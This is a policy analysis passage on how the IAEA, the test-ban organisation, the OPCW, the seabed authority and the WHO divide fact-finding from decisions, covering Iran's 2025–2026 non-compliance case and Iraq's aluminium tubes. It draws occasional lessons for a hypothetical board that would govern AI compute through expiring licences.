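A defender of the Board could point to differences between these cases and Iran's. South Korea's and Egypt's experiments used laboratory quantities of nuclear material, while Iran was hiding the early stages of an enrichment industry. South Korea reported its own work, but Iran admitted much of its program only after outsiders exposed it, and changed its account as inspectors learned more. Carlson thinks the Board should consider similar factors.

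Libya's treatment also fits this defense. Libya had a weapon design, so a Board that judged only the size of the breach would have treated it more harshly than Iran. Libya's full cooperation is the most obvious reason for the milder response.

A critic could reply that these facts are relevant to the penalty, but that the Board must first decide whether a state has broken its agreement. Like Iran, South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare material and experiments. South Korea had enriched uranium to a higher level than Iran had admitted to by late 2003. South Korea was also a US ally, and Egypt was a close partner. Goldschmidt's complaint about selective treatment rests on these two cases, and Iran has often made the same comparison.

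The facts of each case explain how severely the Board responded better than they explain whether it made a finding of non-compliance. In November 2004 the Board could have made a finding against South Korea without seeking a penalty, as it had with Libya, while noting that the breaches were small and had ended. The facts also do little to explain when the Board acted on Iran. It had essentially the same evidence of past breaches in 2003, when it made no finding, as in 2005, when it did.

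Findlay's defense of diplomatic discretion applies most directly to this case. Britain, France and Germany used the delay to get Iran to suspend enrichment, and an automatic finding of non-compliance in 2003 might have prevented that. But whether the Board found Iran non-compliant came to depend partly on how the negotiations were going, which made it easier for Iran to dismiss the eventual finding as political.

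### The report of May 2025

The next finding against Iran began with a request from the Board. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), the governors asked the Director General in November 2024 to produce, by spring 2025 at the latest, a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The staff wrote the report, but the states on the Board chose its subject and roughly when it would appear.

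Rafael Grossi, the Director General, delivered it on 31 May. It covered four places that inspectors had been investigating since 2019. Albright and colleagues, who want a tough line on Iran, summarize its conclusions:

- At Lavisan-Shian, Iran used uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources, the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb.
- At Marivan, it tested explosive systems of the kind that compress a bomb's core.
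- Varamin was a secret pilot plant for converting uranium.
- Turquz-Abad, an open-air warehouse, held material and equipment from the earlier work until 2018.

The report tied these places to a single undeclared program that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors also could not account for some of the uranium from old experiments at a Tehran laboratory. They could not determine whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or still had it outside safeguards. But they reported no credible sign that such a program was continuing.

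Iran replied within days in a long note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that the Board had closed these questions in 2015 and that the Secretariat was relying on forged documents from Israel. It blamed the uranium particles at two of the sites on sabotage. It also complained that the staff had written nine pages about four locations when the Board had asked about two.

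The complaint about Israeli evidence is stronger for some sites than for others. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles in their own samples from Marivan, Varamin and Turquz-Abad, so those conclusions don't rest only on someone else's documents. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly by 2004 that sampling was impossible, so the account of what happened there depends more on information that Iran can't examine and other states can't easily check.

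Outside experts largely agreed about the breaches but not about what the Board should do. Albright and colleagues wanted an immediate report to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found the evidence of past violations compelling but argued that there was still time to negotiate. Grossi, who as head of the technical staff was supplying the evidence against Iran, told the Board on 9 June that he was also working with both governments to support their talks (IAEA, 2025).

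### The June vote and the Israeli attack

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board adopted *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a resolution proposed by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The Board applied all four legal tests available to it, and found that Iran was in non-compliance and that inspectors could not rule out diversion.

The staff report had described what Iran failed to declare, and the Board decided how to classify that failure legally. As in 2005, the resolution deferred reporting Iran to the Security Council. It also supported talks between the United States and Iran, which were due to resume that weekend amid rumors of an Israeli attack (UN Geneva, 2025).

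Iran announced the same day that it would open another enrichment site "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). It notified the IAEA of a plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection, which was planned for 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the IAEA canceled the visit.

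The United States joined the bombing on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and the bombing ended on 24 June. Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of writing a biased report that Western states turned into a resolution and Israel then used as a pretext for war. Grossi said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iranian officials took his statement as evidence that he could have prevented the misunderstanding by speaking sooner.

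The evidence that the vote caused the attack is weak. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in the spring. Israel could not have organized an operation of that size overnight in response to a resolution. Anyone who read the report before the war could also have seen its finding that there was no current program.

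Still, a government can use a finding to justify something it had already decided to do. The resolution gave Israel a new statement from 19 states that Iran was breaking its obligations. Neither the staff nor the Board authorized force, and neither could control how a member state used their words. The Board had some control over the resolution's timing, because it had set the deadline for the report and could have waited for the weekend's talks. It is impossible to know whether waiting would have changed anything.

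### How the inspectors lost access

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to the Director General's November 2025 report, seven of the facilities damaged in the attacks had contained declared nuclear material. Iran did not tell the agency what had happened to that material.

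The most worrying part was the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent that Iran had on the day the attack began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Under the IAEA's standards, they should check such material every month. Grossi has said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it enriched this uranium further and chose to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

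Inspectors regained some access in the autumn. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspections and for a report on the bombed sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, and Iran counted 11 inspections between late August and early November. They did not get into any of the damaged plants, and Grossi reported that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium there, meaning it could no longer connect its earlier measurements to the material's present location and condition.

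On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information and access, which went beyond the cooperation the staff had been able to negotiate with Iran. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran responded by formally canceling the Cairo agreement, which the staff had negotiated. But the agreement was already faltering, since Iran had refused several scheduled inspections and had made all cooperation depend on its national security council.

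### Fifteen months from finding to referral

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The four Western sponsors gave their reasons in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They described the report as mandatory and said the Board had put it off at its meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. They had come to share Carlson's view that a finding obliges the Board to report. But because the Statute sets no deadline, they had been able to use that obligation as a bargaining tool for more than a year.

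The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which began a longer war. On 10 June the Board restated its finding in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), again without a referral. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. They did not, and by September the four sponsors had told the Board that Iran had blocked every inspection since the Board's previous meeting.

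The referral passed by 23 votes to 3. Russia, China and Niger voted against, as they had in November and June. The Board's membership changes only once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the same 35 states were members for all three votes. Each time, 34 of them took part. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23 as abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. The delay therefore seems to have won over a few hesitant governments, but it did not change Iran's behavior.

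Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and would politicize a technical matter. Iran's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that Iran had not been in non-compliance and that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks help explain why inspectors could not reach the bombed plants, but they can't explain Iran's failure to account for uranium at undeclared sites, which was the basis of the original finding and predates the attacks.

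The referral could do little in practice. Russia and China can veto new measures in the Security Council, and the earlier UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through a separate procedure under the 2015 nuclear deal. United Nations meeting records show that a last attempt to keep those sanctions lifted won only 4 of 15 votes. Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee responsible for the sanctions was not functioning when the referral arrived.

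A board that controlled expiring compute licenses could not have postponed its decision in the same way. At each of the five meetings, it would have had to either renew Iran's licenses despite the finding or let them lapse while talks continued.

### The position in late 2026

The referral vote did not end all cooperation, since inspectors returned to Bushehr days later, on 12–15 September. Grossi told the Board in November that they had inspected nowhere else in Iran that quarter. The reactor at Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and was never the main concern.

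In a confidential report on 13 November, the IAEA told member states that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency also still could not verify the highly enriched uranium. Iran had written that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening more attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program and asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential. But according to Albright and colleagues, the May 2025 report had concluded that Iran itself obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

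Iran and the four Western states now disagree about whether inspections are possible. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four states accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the damaged plants (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Grossi was addressing whether inspectors could enter the sites, while Iran's objection is about what might happen to the sites afterward if it revealed what was left in them.

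Iran also wants the IAEA to condemn the attacks. On the first day of the 2025 bombing, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and he cited General Conference resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law. Iran considers this inadequate. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that inspectors could not demand access to the attacked sites until the agency condemned the strikes. The United States has a seat on the Board, so the Board is unlikely to condemn them. Grossi could do so himself, but he would then be judging a member state, which the IAEA normally leaves to the Board.

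## Where do other international bodies draw the line between experts and states?

The IAEA Board could leave Iran's case unreported for fifteen months because its rules specify no consequence for delay. Other treaties set deadlines for states and specify what happens if they miss them. They also give experts very different amounts of power. Under the nuclear test ban, staff supply measurements and leave the conclusions to governments. At the World Health Organization (WHO), one official can declare an international emergency even when most of his expert advisers disagree. Chemical weapons inspections and deep-sea mining permits fall between these extremes, and the outcome in both can depend on whether supporters or opponents must secure the required votes.

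### The test ban: staff measure and states judge

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it and several, including the United States, China and India, have not. Its Executive Council therefore does not exist yet, and its voting rules have not been tested in a dispute. A temporary organization in Vienna already runs most of the monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

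The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for 321 stations. Of these, 170 record vibrations in the ground, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 pick up very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 listen underwater. The host countries own and operate the stations, and the treaty's Technical Secretariat supervises the network. Its International Data Centre estimates where each event happened and how uncertain that estimate is. It then applies standard criteria to screen out events that appear non-nuclear, such as earthquakes and mining blasts.

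The staff have to stop there because the Protocol leaves the final judgment about the nature of an event to the member states. A state that distrusts the standard criteria can supply its own, and the Data Centre will run them for free, but the result counts as that state's product. The same applies when a government asks for expert help identifying the source of an event. The staff could therefore do nearly all the technical work behind an accusation without making it themselves.

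Any member can request an on-site inspection based on data from the network, its own satellites and sensors, or both. The Director-General must inform the accused state within six hours and ask it for an explanation within 72 hours. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If it approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The deadlines are short because aftershocks fade and some of the radioactive gases from an underground explosion decay within weeks.

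Approving an inspection takes 30 votes from a Council of 51. An abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection without voting. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26, and China pressed for the higher number. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five recognized nuclear powers making deals with each other on significant aspects of verification, while other countries tried to influence the preamble.

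States with nuclear technology also have reserved seats, as they do on the IAEA Board. Each of six regions must fill at least a third of its seats with states it selects for their nuclear capabilities, using criteria such as how many monitoring stations they host and how much they pay. Because each region rounds up, these states hold at least 20 of the 51 seats, two fewer than they would need to block an inspection. Unlike at the IAEA, the accused state can't vote on its own case, and neither can the accuser.

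Once inspectors are in the country, the default reverses, and their work continues unless the Council votes to stop it. They send a progress report within 25 days, and stopping the inspection then takes 26 votes within the next 72 hours. If the inspectors recommend finishing early, they finish unless 34 members vote to keep them there. But they need 26 votes in favor before they can drill or stay beyond the normal limit of 60 days.

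The inspectors then report their factual findings. The Council considers whether a violation has occurred, and its decisions on substantive matters normally require 34 votes.

### Chemical weapons inspections: states must act to stop them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors routinely visit sites that states have declared. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also lets any member ask the OPCW for a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites.

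The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that it contains the necessary information and starts preparing for the inspection. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. The requesting state and the state to be inspected can't take part in that vote.

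The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The inspection goes ahead if 11 governments vote against stopping it, abstain or fail to send instructions to their ambassadors in time. The test ban treaty requires 30 votes on its own, larger council to start an inspection. If that council followed the same rule as the 41-member Council, it would need 39 votes to stop one.

States resume their usual role once the inspection ends. The Council reviews the report, decides whether the accused state broke the Convention, and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

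No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. Governments have reason to hesitate, because an accuser has to disclose some of what it knows, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and cleared its rival. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. Members also have gentler options, such as asking another member under Article IX for an explanation, which is due within ten days.

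The power to demand an inspection may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but it would also go unused if it deterred nobody and governments were afraid to invoke it. The default rule removes the Council as an obstacle, but it only operates after a government has made an accusation. An expiring compute license would not depend on an accuser, because every license would come up for renewal on schedule.

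### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

The war in Syria led to the OPCW's largest change in the division between staff and states. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons there, but gave it no mandate to name those responsible. In 2015 the UN Security Council gave that job to a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A single veto could block renewal of the mechanism's mandate, which ran out that November after Russia vetoed attempts to extend it.

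Supporters of attribution then took the question to the Conference, where every OPCW member has a vote and none has a veto. Britain and other countries called a special session in June 2018, a few months after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. The Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This covered cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that use was certain or likely and the earlier mechanism had not issued a report. The decision also allowed the Director-General to help any other member identify the perpetrators of an attack on its territory, if that member asked.

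Russia and other opponents argued that attribution belonged to the Security Council and that the OPCW could not take it on without amending the Convention. A single member can defeat an amendment by voting against it, so requiring one would have restored Russia's veto. Supporters replied that the Convention already made the Conference responsible for ensuring compliance, and that establishing who dropped a bomb was a question of fact. Their second argument was stronger than their first. Identifying an aircraft is fact-finding, but when the aircraft belongs to a government, the finding comes very close to determining that the government broke the treaty.

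The Secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, published in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Jets dropped sarin bombs on the 24th and 30th, and a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on the 25th. Together the attacks harmed at least 106 people. In a second report, in April 2021, the team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter for dropping chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018.

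"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than criminal courts use. Syria refused to let the team in, and the investigators relied on interviews, munition fragments, images, flight information and chemical analysis. The chemical analysis was the easiest part for others to check. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of outside laboratories that analyze samples for the OPCW and must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status.

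The team described itself as a fact-finder and left any finding of non-compliance to the member states. One later report blamed Syria for an attack on Douma. Former inspectors dispute the OPCW's earlier work on that attack. Another report blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack on Marea, which is some evidence against the charge that the team existed only to accuse the Syrian government.

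States acted on the first report in stages. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. The vote was 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. Such decisions need two-thirds of all Council members, so this one would have failed if two of the 29 had abstained. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organization.

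The Conference voted 87 to 15 for the resolution, with 34 abstentions. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so abstentions did not count this time. If they had counted, the resolution would have needed 91 votes and failed. Syria could recover its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed the steps the Council had demanded, so states again made the decision depend on a finding by staff. The suspension was still in force when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

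### Seabed mining: experts decide which side needs the votes

The seabed beyond national waters holds minerals rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese. The International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) describes these resources as the common heritage of humankind. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a member state to sponsor it and the Authority to approve its plan of work.

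The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews each plan first. Its members are specialists in fields such as geology, marine science and law. States nominate them and the Authority's Council elects them, which makes them more independent of governments than the Council's diplomats but less independent than a permanent secretariat would be. They can recommend a plan by a simple majority of those voting.

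If the Commission recommends approving a plan, the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) makes it very hard for the Council to refuse. Rejection requires two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. Three chambers have four seats each and represent, respectively, large consumers or importers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and countries that export the same minerals from land. The fourth consists of developing states. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

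Suppose all 36 members vote and 34 want to reject a plan. If the other two are both in the investors' chamber, that chamber splits two to two, and the plan survives.

When the Commission opposes a plan or makes no recommendation, the plan's supporters instead need two-thirds of the Council's votes, and the plan still fails if a majority in any chamber objects. A plan with 20 supporters and 16 opponents would therefore pass if the Commission had recommended it and fail if it had not. The Council makes the final decision, but when it is divided, the experts' recommendation usually determines the result.

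This protection for miners was part of a political bargain. The 1982 Convention had made the Commission even harder to overrule, because the Council needed consensus to reject a plan the experts supported. But industrial countries objected to much of the Convention's mining regime and did not join it. The 1994 Agreement gave their main interests a chamber each, so the developing majority could not outvote them on permits.

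The Agreement also contains a default rule in case states fail to write regulations. Once a state announces that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining permit, the Council has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan under the general principles of the Convention.

Nauru, a Pacific island state, started this clock in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 with no regulations adopted. Members disagreed about whether the word "consider" allowed them to refuse, and the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without rules. In 2025 the firm applied instead to the US government, which has never joined the Convention. The threat of automatic permission put mining rules at the top of the agenda but did not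 make states agree on them in time, and an applicant backed by a powerful government could apply outside the Convention.

### WHO: one official decides

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General first consults the country where the outbreak is happening. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General must seek the views of an Emergency Committee, made up of outside experts he or she selects from a roster. The committee only advises, and member states have no vote on the declaration.

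The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, tested the limits of this arrangement in 2022, during an outbreak of mpox, the viral disease then called monkeypox. In June his committee agreed by consensus that the outbreak was not an international emergency. At the time, according to WHO (2022), 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases. Cases kept rising, and he reconvened the committee on 21 July.

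The report of that meeting, also from WHO (2022), shows that the evidence was mixed. There were now 14,533 cases in 72 countries, but only five deaths. Among men who have sex with men, each case was producing more than one new case on average, but the virus did not seem able to sustain itself in other groups. The Secretariat rated the global risk as moderate, as it had in June. Fifteen of the 16 members took part and could not agree. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022) reports that a narrow majority opposed a declaration, and The European Conservative's *WHO Declares Monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* gives the split as nine to six.

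Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July anyway. He said the virus was spreading quickly in new ways that scientists understood too little, and that the outbreak met the criteria in the Regulations. No Director-General had declared an emergency before without the committee's endorsement. In January 2020, when a different committee was divided over the new coronavirus, he had waited a week until it agreed.

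The committee members in the mpox case had largely the same data but differed over how much uncertainty justified an international alarm, which is partly a question of values. So the case does not show that the Director-General was right and the majority wrong. The Regulations settled the disagreement by letting the Director-General decide alone, without having to persuade the committee or any government.

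States amended the Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or is likely to do so. The amendments also require the Director-General to tell states who sat on the committee and what evidence supported its recommendations. They create a separate committee of all member states, but its role is only to consult and assist. The Director-General still decides when either level of alarm applies.

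Tedros went further in May 2026, when an Ebola outbreak spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. He declared an emergency on 17 May, before the Emergency Committee had met, which WHO (2026) describes as a first. Health officials had confirmed only ten cases but suspected 246 more in one Congolese province, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). There was no approved vaccine for the Bundibugyo species of the virus.

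The committee met two days later and agreed with the Director-General. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out the committee's recommendations on 22 May. Because both affected governments had accepted the declaration in advance, the Regulations required the committee's views only on what countries should do next. That provision is older than the amendments, but no Director-General had used it this way before.

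These declarations are fast partly because they are not binding. They allow the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless he extends them. A government that closes its borders against his advice faces no penalty.

The amendments bound every government that did not reject them by a deadline, and the United States was among those that objected. At the IAEA, by contrast, silence on an amendment counts as refusal.

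### Choosing what happens when nobody decides

Some IAEA Board decisions would have failed under other bodies' voting thresholds. The test ban's requirement of 30 votes out of 51 would correspond to 21 on the IAEA's 35-member Board. With that threshold, the Board would not have found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, when 17 members voted in favor, or Iran in June 2025, when 19 did. The OPCW Council's requirement of two-thirds of all members would mean 24 votes on the IAEA Board, and the referral of Iran in September 2026 would have fallen one vote short.

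If the Board had used the rule for challenge inspections, a damaging staff report would have gone to the Security Council unless three-quarters of the Board, or 27 members, voted to stop it. No more than six members voted against any of the resolutions on North Korea, Iran or Syria. These figures show that states in the middle, which would rather not offend either side, have a large effect on the outcome, and that the default rule determines which side benefits when they abstain. Governments would probably have bargained and voted differently under other rules, so we can't infer from the figures what would have happened.

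One way to choose a default is to ask which mistake would be harder to undo. An unnecessary inspection costs money and may expose some secrets, but if inspectors arrive too late, the evidence may be gone, so this test supports letting inspections proceed. It counts against the seabed rule, because exploration contracts last 15 years and the deep sea floor recovers very slowly from damage. The seabed rule makes more sense as a concession to investors, who would not spend heavily on exploration if a hostile majority could refuse them a permit.

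An organization that held compute keys could keep chips running by default, for example by instructing its signing machine to renew existing licenses unless the board voted against renewal. It could also change the default by stage, as the test ban does, so that ordinary computing continued without a vote but a much larger training run needed the board's approval. The right choice would depend on whether members feared a dangerous run more than a wrongful shutdown, and they might disagree.

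| Decision | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Vote needed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban: start an inspection | Monitoring staff and the requesting state | Executive Council of 51 | 30 in favor | No inspection |
| Test ban: continue it after the progress report | Inspectors | Executive Council | 26 against, to stop it | It continues |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | The requesting state, then inspectors | The requesting state, unless the Executive Council of 41 objects | 31 against, to stop it | It goes ahead |
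| Chemical weapons: penalty for attacks in Syria | Secretariat's investigation team | Conference of all members | Two-thirds of votes cast | No penalty |
| Seabed: plan that experts recommend | Legal and Technical Commission | Council of 36 | Two-thirds of votes cast and a majority in each chamber, to reject it | Approved, normally after 60 days |
| Seabed: plan that experts do not recommend | Legal and Technical Commission | Council of 36 | Two-thirds of votes cast, with no chamber opposed | Not approved |
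| WHO: international health emergency | Affected states, Secretariat and Emergency Committee | Director-General | None | No emergency |

The test ban's high threshold makes it difficult for a few states to use inspections to harass a rival or look around its military bases. Nuclear powers wanted that protection before they signed. But a real violator would need only 22 states to vote no or abstain to block an inspection, and none of them would have to defend the violation in public.

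Challenge inspections avoid that problem because a single government can trigger one even when the Council is hesitant, but that government then bears the whole political burden of the accusation. Giving attribution to the OPCW's staff spread that burden more widely and produced a public account of who was responsible that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. But it also drew the staff into the dispute, because Syria and Russia attacked their reports as political, and states eventually agreed on only a mild penalty.

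The seabed rule gives applicants a prompt and fairly predictable answer once they have satisfied the experts. It also makes expert mistakes harder for states to correct, and gives states a strong reason to fight over who sits on the Commission.

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency without a vote, but there is no immediate way to correct a bad decision. Governments can tolerate this because they are free to ignore WHO's advice, whereas they could not ignore a decision enforced with a compute key.

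## Why separate findings from decisions, and when should experts decide?

When decisions carry penalties, as at the IAEA and the OPCW, staff usually establish the facts and states decide how to respond. Defenders of this division give three reasons. First, technical staff know more than diplomats and have less to gain from a particular answer. Second, decisions that leave some states worse off need to be made by people whom others can hold responsible. Third, an official who does both jobs will probably do both worse, because governments that dislike the decision will attack the evidence, and an official who wants a certain decision may slant the evidence toward it.

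The dispute over Iraq's nuclear program in 2002 and 2003 is a good test of the claim about staff, because inspectors and governments examined much of the same evidence and disagreed in public, and investigators later found out who was right.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and obtained samples from a seized shipment. Iraq could have used such tubes for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, or as the bodies of small artillery rockets. The agencies disagreed about which use was intended, according to the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a panel appointed by President George W. Bush. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and grew more confident when US Army specialists said the tubes would make poor rockets. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's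 nuclear expertise, thought rockets more likely. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In October 2002, most agencies nonetheless judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and cited the tubes as "compelling evidence".

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. On 27 January 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes appeared to fit Iraq's account of a rocket program and would not suit centrifuges without modification, but that his staff were still investigating. He added that Iraq had broken a Security Council resolution just by trying to buy them. His statement was published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

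Nine days later, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council there was no sign Iraq had ever given up its nuclear weapons program, PBS (2003) reported. He conceded that the tubes were suitable for rockets but said Iraq could adapt them for centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, left out the concession and said the tubes "are needed for the centrifuges".

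By 7 March, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. In that day's update to *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei said that centrifuge manufacturing experts had studied the tubes. Iraq had handed over designs, purchase records and committee minutes. These showed that its engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and had revised those specifications each time the project stalled and a new committee reviewed it. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes probably had nothing to do with centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

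He also dismissed documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. His staff had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found they were "not authentic". The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), an internal note written four days later, did not dispute this. It recorded that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it gave them to the IAEA. But Warrick (2003) reported in the *Washington Post* that Powell repeated the claim about the tubes on the same day ElBaradei rejected it.

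The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported that three senior Iraqi nuclear scientists also told interviewers that Iraq had made no effort to use the tubes in centrifuges.

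The IAEA's staff were therefore right on both points, and before the war began they had shown how they reached their conclusions. This supports the claim that impartial staff can be more reliable than governments, but the case has limits. The Department of Energy, a government agency, was also right about the tubes. The inspectors also had access to Iraqi sites and records, which Iraq granted under threat of invasion. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret program.

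The US agencies' mistakes don't clearly support keeping experts away from politics either. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the analysts assumed it was doing so again. They came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and they treated its explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. An international secretariat could make the same mistake. In 2003 it helped that a second group of experts, with a different employer and different sources, was also studying the tubes.

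Separating the tasks can also cause errors, because doubts get lost when one group passes its findings to another. Before Powell's speech, intelligence officials had serious doubts about an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, even though he was trying to remove weak claims from the speech.

ElBaradei mostly reported facts, but in January he also told the Council that a few more months of inspections would be "a valuable investment in peace". This advice about whether to go to war may have been good, but a government that favored war could use it to portray his findings as advocacy.

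### How much proof is enough?

Even neutral inspectors are rarely certain, so someone has to choose how much proof to require. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50 percent chance that a state is hiding a weapons program. If missing a real program would do four times as much harm as accusing an innocent state, a board should act whenever the probability is above 20 percent, so it should act in this case. If a false accusation would do four times as much harm, perhaps because it could start a war, the board should wait until the probability is above 80 percent. The threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false accusation and M is the harm from missing a violation. Inspectors can estimate the probability, but their training doesn't give them the right values for F and M.

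A finding often depends on a standard of proof, which is probably the most serious objection to separating findings from decisions. IAEA staff concluded that the bombed building in Syria was "very likely" a reactor, and OPCW investigators asked whether there were "reasonable grounds" to blame the Syrian air force. If states had insisted on proof beyond reasonable doubt, the same evidence might have led to no finding.

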